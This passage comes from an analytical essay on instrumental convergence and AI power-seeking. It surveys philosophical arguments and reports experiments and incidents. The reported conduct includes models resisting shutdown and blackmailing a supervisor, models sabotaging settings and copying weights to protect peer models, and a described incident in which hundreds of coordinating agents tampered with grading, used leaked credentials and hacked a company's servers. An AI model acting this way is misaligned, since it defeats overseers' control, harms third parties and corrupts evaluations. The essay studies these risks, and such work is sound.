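To show why counting can't settle that, he imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped these numbers, he would rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour some crime. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make it more likely that he would have grown up to be a criminal.

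Thorstad can be confident about the old lady because we know a fair amount about how people acquire their values, but we know much less about how training gives an AI system its goals. Engineers can see what a system does, but many goals can fit the same behaviour, as in Krakovna and Kramar's model. Thorstad grants that bad goals may be hard to detect, since advanced systems are difficult to interpret and a system with a bad goal may have an incentive to hide it.

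There is also some reason to think that training errs towards making models want high scores. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that current methods have this effect, and that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. A model that wanted high scores would have a reason to gain control over whatever determines them.

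This is the most worrying of the three replies, but the counting argument still fails. Being unable to check which goal a system has learned doesn't make every goal equally likely. And if Christiano is right about what training rewards, the argument for expecting power-seeking rests on the evidence about training, and the shuffled goals add little to it.

### Gallow's random desires

Some people hoped that convergence would let them predict an agent's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about the agent. Gallow tested this hope with decision theory in *Instrumental Convergence?* (a draft of the paper later titled "Instrumental Divergence"). He asked what an ideally rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random, and found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more options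 later.

The raffle shows how slight such a bias can be. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from Gallow.) Suppose one ticket wins a bicycle for certain, another a kayak for certain, and a third gives even odds of a piano or a telescope. If the agent's value for each prize is an independent random number between 0 and 1, it will pick the third ticket about 29% of the time and each of the others about 35% of the time. The average of two random numbers is rarely very high, so the gamble is less often the best of the three. Without the kayak ticket, the agent picks the bicycle and the gamble equally often, and the bias disappears.

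The bias towards keeping one's desires appears when an agent expects to choose between two prizes later. If it still has its present desires, it will choose the prize it now prefers, which is worth 2/3 on average. If unrelated desires have replaced them, its choice will be random by its present standards, and the prize will be worth 1/2 on average. The agent therefore has a reason to give something up to keep its present desires.

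Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, and an agent that gives up a goal doesn't violate that requirement, because it no longer has the goal. That may show that giving up a goal isn't irrational, but an agent that still has the goal has an incentive to avoid giving it up later. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon in April but expects to lose interest by February has a good reason in January to promise a friend that she'll run it.

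A preference for keeping options open can be weak or strong, depending on the alternatives. Imagine an agent with 100 possible actions, 99 of which lead to a single outcome each, while the last leads to a choice between two. If the agent's desires are random, the last action is best with probability 2/101, which is twice the probability for any other action, but one of the other 99 is still best 98% of the time. If the last action led to a choice among 900 outcomes, the agent would take it about 90% of the time.

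People who expect AI systems to seek power think that taking over is like the second case, but Gallow doubts it. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. A tendency to preserve options also differs from a tendency to make them as secure as possible. For example, a man who leaves a spare key with his neighbour preserves an option, but it would be odd to expect him to post a guard outside her house to protect the key.

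Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. His first point about disempowerment is easier to resist than his second. An agent that controlled everything could in principle leave people free to interact with it, so it would lose options only if it took power in a way that destroyed them. His second point matters more, since real agents have to give something up for extra security. In any case, nobody will pick an AI system's desires at random. Thorstad objects that theorems that leave out designers can show only that designers should use some judgement. To show that their judgement will fail, we need an argument about how designers work and what they can control.

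### Scruples, competing goals and limited goals

An agent with several goals may forgo power if pursuing it would set back its other goals, depending on how much weight it gives each one. Thorstad points out that a system can be slightly misaligned without endangering anyone, for instance by placing a little too much value on situations in which people drink green tea. He describes two ways that misalignment could be bad enough to matter. In catastrophic underweighting, the system gives far too little weight to the wrong of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so much that the progress it could realistically make on that goal outweighs the harm to people.

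One goal can quickly swamp the others even in a system that cares about people quite a lot. If the system values human self-government at 1,000 and each additional data centre at 1, it will give up self-government for 1,001 data centres. Adding other modest goals won't necessarily help, because a single goal whose value keeps growing can eventually outweigh them all.

An agent might also object to seizing power in itself, as a judge might refuse a bribe regardless of what the money would buy. Philosophers call this attitude non-consequentialist because it concerns the action itself and not only its results. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. These possibilities cancel out, so the usefulness of power makes the agent more likely to seek it than to avoid it.

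Suppose the value an agent places on power for its own sake is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. If power is also worth 1 to the agent as a means to other things, it will want power overall in 55% of cases. If power is worth 8 as a means, it will want power in 90% of cases.

But developers are not ignorant in this way, since they try to train systems that won't take power. If their training lowers the whole range by 5, so that it runs from −15 to 5, the figures fall to 30% and 65%. Such training helps, but it helps least when power is most useful, which is the case that worries Tarsney.

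A strict prohibition would work differently, since no gain could outweigh it, but it would be hard to decide what it prohibits. A system that would never overthrow a government might still make itself so useful to that government that ministers no longer dared to switch it off. People would disagree about whether that counts as seizing power, and it isn't obvious which view a trained system would take.

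Limiting an agent's goal could also reduce its reason to seek power. An agent whose only goal is to book a flight by five o'clock has no use for anything that happens at six. Power can help it only if it gets that power before the deadline, and it will probably manage the booking anyway, so it has little to gain from a risky bid for power and a lot to lose. An agent that cares only about the temperature in one greenhouse has a similar reason to leave the rest of the world alone, unless someone threatens the greenhouse. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips had a use for more resources only because acquiring them had no downside, but seizing resources from people who object does have one.

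Limited goals, such as booking one flight, seem to make seeking power less attractive to an AI system. They also make the system less useful to customers, many of whom would like an agent that can run a business for years. And a system given a limited task may not have learned a limited goal. After booking thousands of flights in training, it might care only about the current booking or about bookings in general, and we might not be able to tell which from how it handles the task.

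### Whether understanding human values is enough

In many stories about AI catastrophe, a machine takes its instructions too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Simple programs have made smaller versions of this mistake. In one experiment that Thorstad mentions, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

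Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" (2023) that this problem is less serious for language agents, which keep their goals and plans in ordinary sentences and use a language model to interpret them. Engineers can write a goal such as "cure cancer without hurting anyone" in English and rely on the model's knowledge of what people mean by it, so they don't need to find a formula for it.

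Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused, explaining that it would be trying to save lives, not to cause needless harm. He also asked about a game in which an agent trained to open chests with keys had learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. GPT-4o answered that hoarding keys would be counterproductive. Thorstad thinks that as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, they'll make fewer such mistakes, much as people do.

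He and other critics also raise what Thorstad calls the wise fool problem. In many stories about AI catastrophe, the system is wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why doing so is wrong.

One reply is that a system can understand a value without holding it. A con artist, for example, has to understand honesty very well because he needs to know what honest people expect. GPT-4o's answers show that it could recognise an atrocity and say the right thing about it, but training rewards such answers, so they are weak evidence of what a system would do if it could act unobserved. A system can also be intelligent, understand an objection perfectly well, and still not care about it. Thorstad accepts that superintelligent systems might lack moral motivation, but he says that people who predict catastrophe have to argue for this. It isn't enough to show that the systems' morals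 will be imperfect, since everyone's are.

A better understanding of its instructions still makes a system safer if it is trying to do what they mean, and Russell's literal-minded machine becomes a less likely threat. Understanding helps much less if training has given the system some other aim, because it can then use what it knows about people to pursue that aim. So Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is stronger for a system that takes its goals from written instructions than for one that engineers have also trained heavily by trial and error to get high scores.

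Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AI systems with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely, as long as they do so on the inputs that matter. This requires less than giving a machine a complete human conscience, but it is still hard to check, because those inputs include occasions when the system really could take power, and nobody can safely set up such an occasion as a test.

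### Whether convergence predicts anything

Everything so far assumes that AI systems have fairly stable goals and act on them. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a paper by Anthropic researchers that casts some doubt on this. The researchers tested how consistently models answer the same problem over many attempts. As the problems got harder, the models' errors became more scattered and less systematic. The researchers predict that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

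Kinne objects that the method measures errors against benchmark answers, so it can't tell us much about open-ended work where there is no answer key. An agent can also make scattered mistakes while pursuing a consistent goal, as a bad chess player does when she tries to win every game.

Agents may also face pressure to make their goals more consistent. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace argues that an agent with incoherent preferences has an incentive to reform them. The traveller who kept paying for trips between Memphis, Chicago and New York might never work out what is wrong, but if she does, she has a reason to change her preferences. The argument is about the direction in which agents will tend to change, and they might change slowly or stop well short of anything like a single fixed goal.

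Arepo (2026), who disclaims expertise in the field, argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that people have always defined the concept so vaguely that it may never have produced a meaningful prediction, and suspects that nobody can fix it. Arepo thinks that even the best interpretation predicts AI behaviour poorly, and that sweeping forecasts of this kind, made before there was any evidence, have rarely come true. Arepo thinks people worried about AI takeover still rely heavily on the concept, including when they interpret the 2026 attack on the software company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Arepo would like them to replace it with something more grounded.

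Critics can fairly call Bostrom's original statement vague. He wrote of a "wide range" of goals and of "many" agents, and it is hard to say what observation would prove him wrong. Tarsney's definitions and those of Turner and colleagues are exact, but their versions of the thesis are about random or shuffled goals, which real systems don't have. These exact versions are coherent but predict little by themselves, and Bostrom's version predicts something only when we add facts about a particular system.

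That is a real weakness, but it is more accurate to call the concept of convergence incomplete than incoherent. Many useful generalisations have the same weakness. "Companies try to make money" is vague and has many exceptions, yet it helps us guess what an unfamiliar company will do. Likewise, if we know that a system makes long plans and that shutdown would ruin them, convergence gives us a reason to check whether it resists shutdown. If it doesn't, we've learned something about how it chooses its plans.

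Agents might also pursue power when they have nothing to gain from it. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that reinforcement learning could leave a model with a tendency to seek power that serves no further goal. Persona selection, in which a model takes on one of the characters it learned from its training text, could have the same effect. Such a model might be excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether a particular break-in would advance a larger plan, so it could successfully carry out dangerous actions as part of a scheme that had no plausible chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from systems that seek power only when it makes sense to. If he's right, we can't assume that a system won't seek power just because the attempt would be foolish.

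## What AI systems have done in experiments and incidents

A model that copies its own files to another computer may be seeking power, following an instruction, or imitating fiction from its training data. A case supports the convergence argument only if the system took or kept power because this helped it achieve another goal, nobody had told it to, and it hadn't misread what people wanted.

Researchers usually offer other explanations for such cases. One is ambiguity, where a model gets conflicting instructions and guesses wrongly which matters more. Another is imitation of the people and fictional machines in its training text. A third is reward hacking, where a model gets a reward without doing the work its designers wanted.

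Reward hacking and instrumental convergence can both explain the same act. A system that breaks into a server to get a high score is hacking its reward and also seeking power as a means to that score. Imitation is more of a competing explanation, because a model that plays a character who fears death isn't using survival to achieve anything.

Researchers tell these apart by looking at what a model did and at its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. That text helps, but it may leave out some of what led to the action.

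### Shutdown tests

According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the most comprehensive test of whether models resist being switched off comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next problem. Partway through, they told each model that using the command again would start a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

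Thorstad isn't surprised by this, because the models were told to finish the problems, and nothing they were told suggested that shutdown would do more than interrupt them. He finds it more surprising that telling them to comply didn't always work. With an added instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and fell to 2% when they wrote that the instruction took priority over all others.

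The main confound is that the original set-up gave the models two conflicting instructions without ranking them. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its reasoning. They concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown notice was the real puzzle. They compare the model to a player in an escape room who hears that picking up the key will end the game and suspects the announcement is part of the game.

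Gemini no longer resisted shutdown when researchers told it that complying took priority. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and in o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Thorstad adds that the models also stopped resisting when researchers told them they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

That last result is hard to reconcile with a general wish to survive, since a model with such a wish should resist deletion at least as much as an interruption. But it is compatible with avoiding shutdown as a means of finishing the maths, because a model told that shutdown takes priority over the maths no longer has that reason to keep running.

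Thorstad also objects that the models risked no serious harm by resisting, that this is one study of one task, and that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. The last objection is fair about disobedience, because only Grok 4 often resisted after an instruction to comply. It is less fair about the original result, in which all three of the most capable models resisted at very high rates. Even so, the tests support only the modest conclusion that some models could work out that shutdown would stop their task, and acted on this when their instructions seemed to allow it.

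### Blackmail

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, it reported a test in which it gave the model access to fictional emails. The model could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic then tested models from other companies in similar scenarios. According to its summary, quoted in part in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to cause harm when they had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. The harms included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have killed someone. Anthropic attributed this behavior to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion. At the time,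 it knew of no such case in real use.

The scenario itself is the main confound. It puts a threat, a deadline and a guilty secret in the same batch of emails, which makes the plot predictable to anyone who has read a few thrillers, and possibly to a model trained on them.

The wording of the prompts also matters. Many tests of this kind stress how important it is for the model to achieve its original goal. Fortune (2026) reports that when researchers at Google DeepMind left this language out, the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing. The researchers also noted that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. This suggests that the danger in ordinary use is smaller than in these tests. It also fits the convergence argument, because an agent with no strong goal has little to gain from avoiding shutdown.

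Another of Anthropic's experiments fits poorly with the idea that models protect themselves as a means to other goals. The company gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have exactly the same priorities and perform better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others distrusted the claim about the replacement, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical without giving a reason. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

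If the models had believed what Anthropic told them, they would have concluded that their survival was useless to the company. This version is therefore some of the best evidence that models may try to survive for no further purpose, and it gives only weak support to the idea that they treat survival as a means. It is also in tension with DeepMind's finding that self-preservation nearly disappears without a strong goal. The scenarios were different, and the same models would have to be tested in both to find out which difference mattered.

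### Models that protect other models

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz studied whether AI models would protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another AI system, then put it in situations where that system faced shutdown. They never asked the model to protect its peer.

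All eight models acted to protect peer models from shutdown at least some of the time. Their methods included slipping errors into their answers, changing system settings to disable the shutdown, pretending to comply when they expected monitoring, and trying to copy model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside servers. The highest rate of this behaviour was 99%, which was not typical. Models protected peers more if those peers had cooperated with them, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. They resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

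Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that none of the prompts stressed the importance of the model's task, so DeepMind's explanation of the earlier tests doesn't easily apply here. But telling a model about its history with another system might be a strong hint that the history is meant to matter, as such details usually do in a story.

The behaviour is hard to explain as a means to completing the task. An agent could have good reason to protect a useful partner, but that would not explain why it protected an uncooperative one. The researchers also found that protecting the peer overrode the goal they had assigned. They suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Safety training might also have taught the models to avoid harm, and they might have applied this to deleting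 a program. If any of these explanations is right, a model can resist human control for reasons quite different from those Omohundro and Bostrom described.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, not in an experiment staged to see whether models would misbehave. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and the other was a research model OpenAI never intended to release.

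OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, tried to isolate each one from the others and from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

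Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

Much of what is known about the agents' reasoning comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined the records of about 1,300 agents. Some agents with impossible tasks had noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and on 8 July one of them began to use the store as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

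Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without using the flaw. They could have submitted these and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their records to see how they got the flags. OpenAI was not running such a check, but the agents spent several days looking for ways to get around it by swapping the target software for an easier version, falsifying their own records or tampering with the grading.

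Some of the agents thought Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and AI models, might hold clues about the scorer. One agent found login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Others found weaknesses in the company's systems, and about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on production servers, gained administrator-level control of part of the infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained administrator credentials for OpenAI's package store. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

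### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. METR had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could receive several labels.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
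| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 acted mainly to find solutions or records. The two reasons were often hard to tell apart, and METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

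The agents that sought credentials or infrastructure come closest to the behaviour that Omohundro predicted. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help, but aimed to find something useful and share it. Carlsmith's view of power as a stock of options fits this behaviour quite well, because an agent that doesn't know which resources it will need has reason to acquire any it finds.

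The agents' interest in this access also seems to have depended on its usefulness. One agent, which had organised much of the effort to cheat, sent others to check whether Hugging Face's systems connected to the software it was supposed to attack. They found no connection, and the first agent appears to have lost interest, although METR's record of it ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time.

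The agents treated their own survival in a similar way. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing but would give the others information. Before one of these, another agent asked the volunteer to accept "permadeath". Many volunteers had little time left, or believed they had already spoiled their records by seeing the flag too early. One still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up, but then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent called off a planned experiment because it put its score at too much risk. Agents might well behave this way if they valued continued operation for what they could still achieve, but not if they had an instinct to survive.

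An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help anyone else after its run ended. Some agents wrote about fairness and altruism towards their peers, and one reasoned that it should "obey collective". OpenAI trains its models to work together when it gives them a tool for doing so, and METR thinks some agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. Imitation of people probably contributed too, though neither report can show how much.

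It is safer to treat the attack by 700 agents as one large event than as 700 independent pieces of evidence. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, and they were reading the same messages. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

Ambiguity about what the task allowed is a poor explanation for this behavior, though it is a more plausible one for the shutdown tests. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, and many agents wrote that it wasn't. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered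 this manipulative. Between three and six agents thought about alerting a human, but none did.

The agents often reasoned about how to get past automated scorers and security checks, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do, and was fairly cautious about it.

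METR's conclusions are weaker because its three investigators had too much text to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule that out. The investigators also couldn't question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

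### Where the behaviour came from

After the attack, OpenAI went back through its training records and found earlier versions of the same behaviour.

In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp but had no provided way to set it. The agent searched its environment, gave itself full administrative control, changed the time and also received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

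The message board also had precursors. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI found that such improvised communication was rare in training, but that the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have had, rose sharply over the same run.

OpenAI correctly calls all this reward hacking, but it may also show how convergence can work through training, without any agent reasoning from first principles about the value of power. Extra access helped agents copy a library and change the time on a post. If access helps with many tasks, training on many tasks will often reward agents for getting it, and they may acquire a general habit of looking for more whenever they are stuck. An agent with that habit might seek access even when it has no good use for it, which is close to the misguided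 power-seeking that Taylor expects. OpenAI's data are consistent with this account but don't establish it, since they come from the company's own review of a few training runs.

The habit may also take time to appear. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. OpenAI regards the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from peers all at once. That combination may well have been rare, but companies want persistent agents, and OpenAI admits that it can't ensure every task in a large training run has a legitimate solution.

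Instructions and surrounding software still made a big difference. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the prompts and software from its public products. This resembles DeepMind's result with the shutdown tests, although here the models were already disregarding one clear instruction about which methods to use. The reduction is valuable, but a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at a time could still see some break-ins.

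### Short tasks and long-term goals

The shutdown tests and the Hugging Face incident are reasonable evidence that some models will resist interruption or gain unauthorised access when it seems to help with their current task. The blackmail and peer-preservation tests add that models may resist shutdown for other reasons. No agent in these cases was known to have a goal reaching years ahead, and the argument about takeover is mostly about agents that do. The maths test ended once the model had answered the last problem, and an ExploitGym agent stopped soon after it submitted its flag. Like the flight-booking agent, these agents had little use for power that they would only gain later.

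Short-lived agents can keep a longer project going. The agent that started the main message board learned that a newcomer had the same task and far more time left. It handed over its notes, and the newcomer then coordinated work by hundreds of others. Each agent only had to see that the accumulated tools and credentials would help with its own task, so none needed a long-term goal.

People who work on these questions disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that the problem looks manageable when a model gets a new goal in each session, because the people who write its instructions can set limits each time, and better models should understand those limits better. Others argue that almost any goal may lead a model to the same means, so the people instructing it would have to anticipate each harmful one or find a general rule that the model reliably follows. The shutdown tests support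 the more hopeful view, but the Hugging Face incident supports the other, because the agents understood the limit and looked for a way round it.

One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. METR's investigation did not cover whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Early on 12 July, all the agents METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack stopped running, probably because an outside process killed them. They had been gaining access for less than two days, and we don't know what they would have done with more access.

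## How an AI's pursuit of power conflicts with what humans want the world to be like

An AI system can gain power without anyone losing it. If it invents a cheaper battery, it can do more than before, and so can everyone who buys one. Anyone who expects a conflict therefore has to explain why the system would gain power at people's expense.

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend can therefore bring about any outcome with certainty, so they all have absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, at the same time.

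If one friend wants anchovies, another can't stand them, and neither will give way, power over the order is rivalrous, because each can get the pizza he wants only if the other can't prevent it. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. The conflict also depends on there being only one pizza. If the friends could order one each, both could have what they want. An AI and humanity could likewise want very different things and live in peace if they didn't need the same resources.

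Bales distinguishes two meanings of "power" in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Power-to is the capacity to do things, and power-over is the capacity to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer may gain power-to by becoming rich, while her patients gain it by becoming healthy. Illegitimate power over someone, by contrast, always comes at that person's expense. The convergence thesis is about power-to, so it doesn't directly imply that people will lose anything.

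An AI that seeks power might leave people worse off. It might take resources that people need, or use up the ones that are easy to get. It might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Or it might change the world in ways that make it harder to live in, as poisoning a forest does for whoever lives there next.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, doubt that a capable agent will always take one of these routes. They expect it to put itself in a position to succeed whatever happens, but that needn't involve controlling the resources that matter to humanity. For example, a great mathematician who wants to prove theorems has to stay alive and pay her rent. She would cross the street for ten million dollars, but she might not spend years getting rich. Some goals might make it crucial to control one of Jupiter's moons, which people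 could manage without. Levinstein and Rushing think a takeover becomes more attractive if the AI sees people as a threat to its survival, or needs large amounts of a material that people also need. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

### An agent with no interest in the human region

Some people have argued that the universe has so many resources that a powerful AI would leave us alone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model for examining this argument.

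They divide the universe into *n* regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Its resources determine which actions it can take, and those actions may use up resources or produce more. A resource can be energy, matter or a technology. What happens in one region affects the others only through the agent's stock of resources. The agent wants the highest possible total value at the end:

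U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

Here *s*₁ is the final state of region 1, U₁ is the value the agent places on that state, and so on. The agent is indifferent to a region if it places the same value on every state the region could be in.

An agent may take resources from a region where humans live even if it is indifferent to what happens there. The region may contain what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions that returns all the resources the agent puts in and produces extra. Building solar panels is an example. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan includes taking resources from the human region. A plan that takes a cheap lunch there and uses the extra resources elsewhere gets the same value from the human region as a plan that leaves it alone, because the agent is indifferent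 to that region, and gets more value from everywhere else.

A similar result holds for an agent that cares a little about the human region. It will still take resources if its gains elsewhere exceed the difference in value, by its own standards, between the region's best and worst possible states. The rapid swamping that Thorstad describes would work this way.

Suppose the human region contains 100 units of resources, extracting them uses up 5, and each unit is worth 1 to the agent when used elsewhere. Stripping the region then gains the agent 95, so it will leave people alone only if it values doing so at 95 or more. Finding an asteroid belt with 10,000 units doesn't change this, because the agent can take those and still gain 95 by stripping the region.

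So for the agent to spare the region, at least one of the following has to be true:

- Extraction costs as much as it yields, perhaps because people can fight back.
- The agent has no use for more resources.
- It can get more from the region by trading with people than by taking what they have.
- It cares enough about leaving people alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that extracting resources on Earth would use more than it yields. A square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and living things store about a hundred million joules per square metre, or ten days' worth of sunlight. People already get a surplus from these resources, and a more capable agent could presumably do so too.

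The theorems show that the agent will take something from the human region, but not that it will take everything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, for the stronger claim. Each region is a row of cells containing a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more than others.

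Suppose the humans' row reads 0110 and they want to keep it that way. If the agent gives their region no weight, and there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to improve, it will burn at least three of the four cells. If it gives their region a lot of weight, it may burn one 0 and use the energy to change the other, which leaves X111. This is an improvement by the agent's standards, since the region now has three 1s instead of two, but the humans still don't have 0110. For them to get what they want, the agent has to care about roughly the same things they do, not just about what happens in their region.

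Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the agent in their model always finds the best plan, which no real system could do, and that it stands outside the universe it acts on. They expect an imperfect agent to strip a region of its resources too, if it can work out how.

### Whether designers could easily fix this

Thorstad finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to his own indifference to the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning. But the argument about AI risk is supposed to apply to many agents that do care about people, and what those agents do depends on how they make trade-offs. To predict catastrophe, we would have to show that such an agent is likely to find an option that permanently disempowers humanity and still judge it the best one available. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't show this, because they leave open how much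 the agent cares.

Thorstad also points out that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the agent, presumably from its designers. They could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. If that failed, they could have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's value by that probability or by its square. Or the agent could ignore any action for which the probability was too low.

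The best reply to the first suggestion is that a larger weight would get the humans more 1s, but they want 0110. Designers would also need to specify the right state, and in a trained system they can't directly set either the weight or the state. Thorstad could answer that AI systems already understand fairly well what people want, and that an estimate of what people would find catastrophic uses that understanding.

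But multiplying by a probability doesn't help much when the stakes are high. Suppose an action is worth a million to the agent and there is a 1% chance that people would find it acceptable. Multiplied by the square of that probability, the action is still worth 100, so the agent will choose it over a harmless action worth 50. A strict cut-off on the probability would rule it out, and seems the better safeguard. The system would still have to estimate honestly and notice when a series of acceptable actions added up to an unacceptable one.

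Thorstad is right that the model gives us no reason to expect an AI to be indifferent to people. Whether it would be depends on how it is trained. But the model still shows why abundant resources elsewhere wouldn't protect us from an indifferent AI if it could gain more resources than it used by taking ours.

### How much is enough

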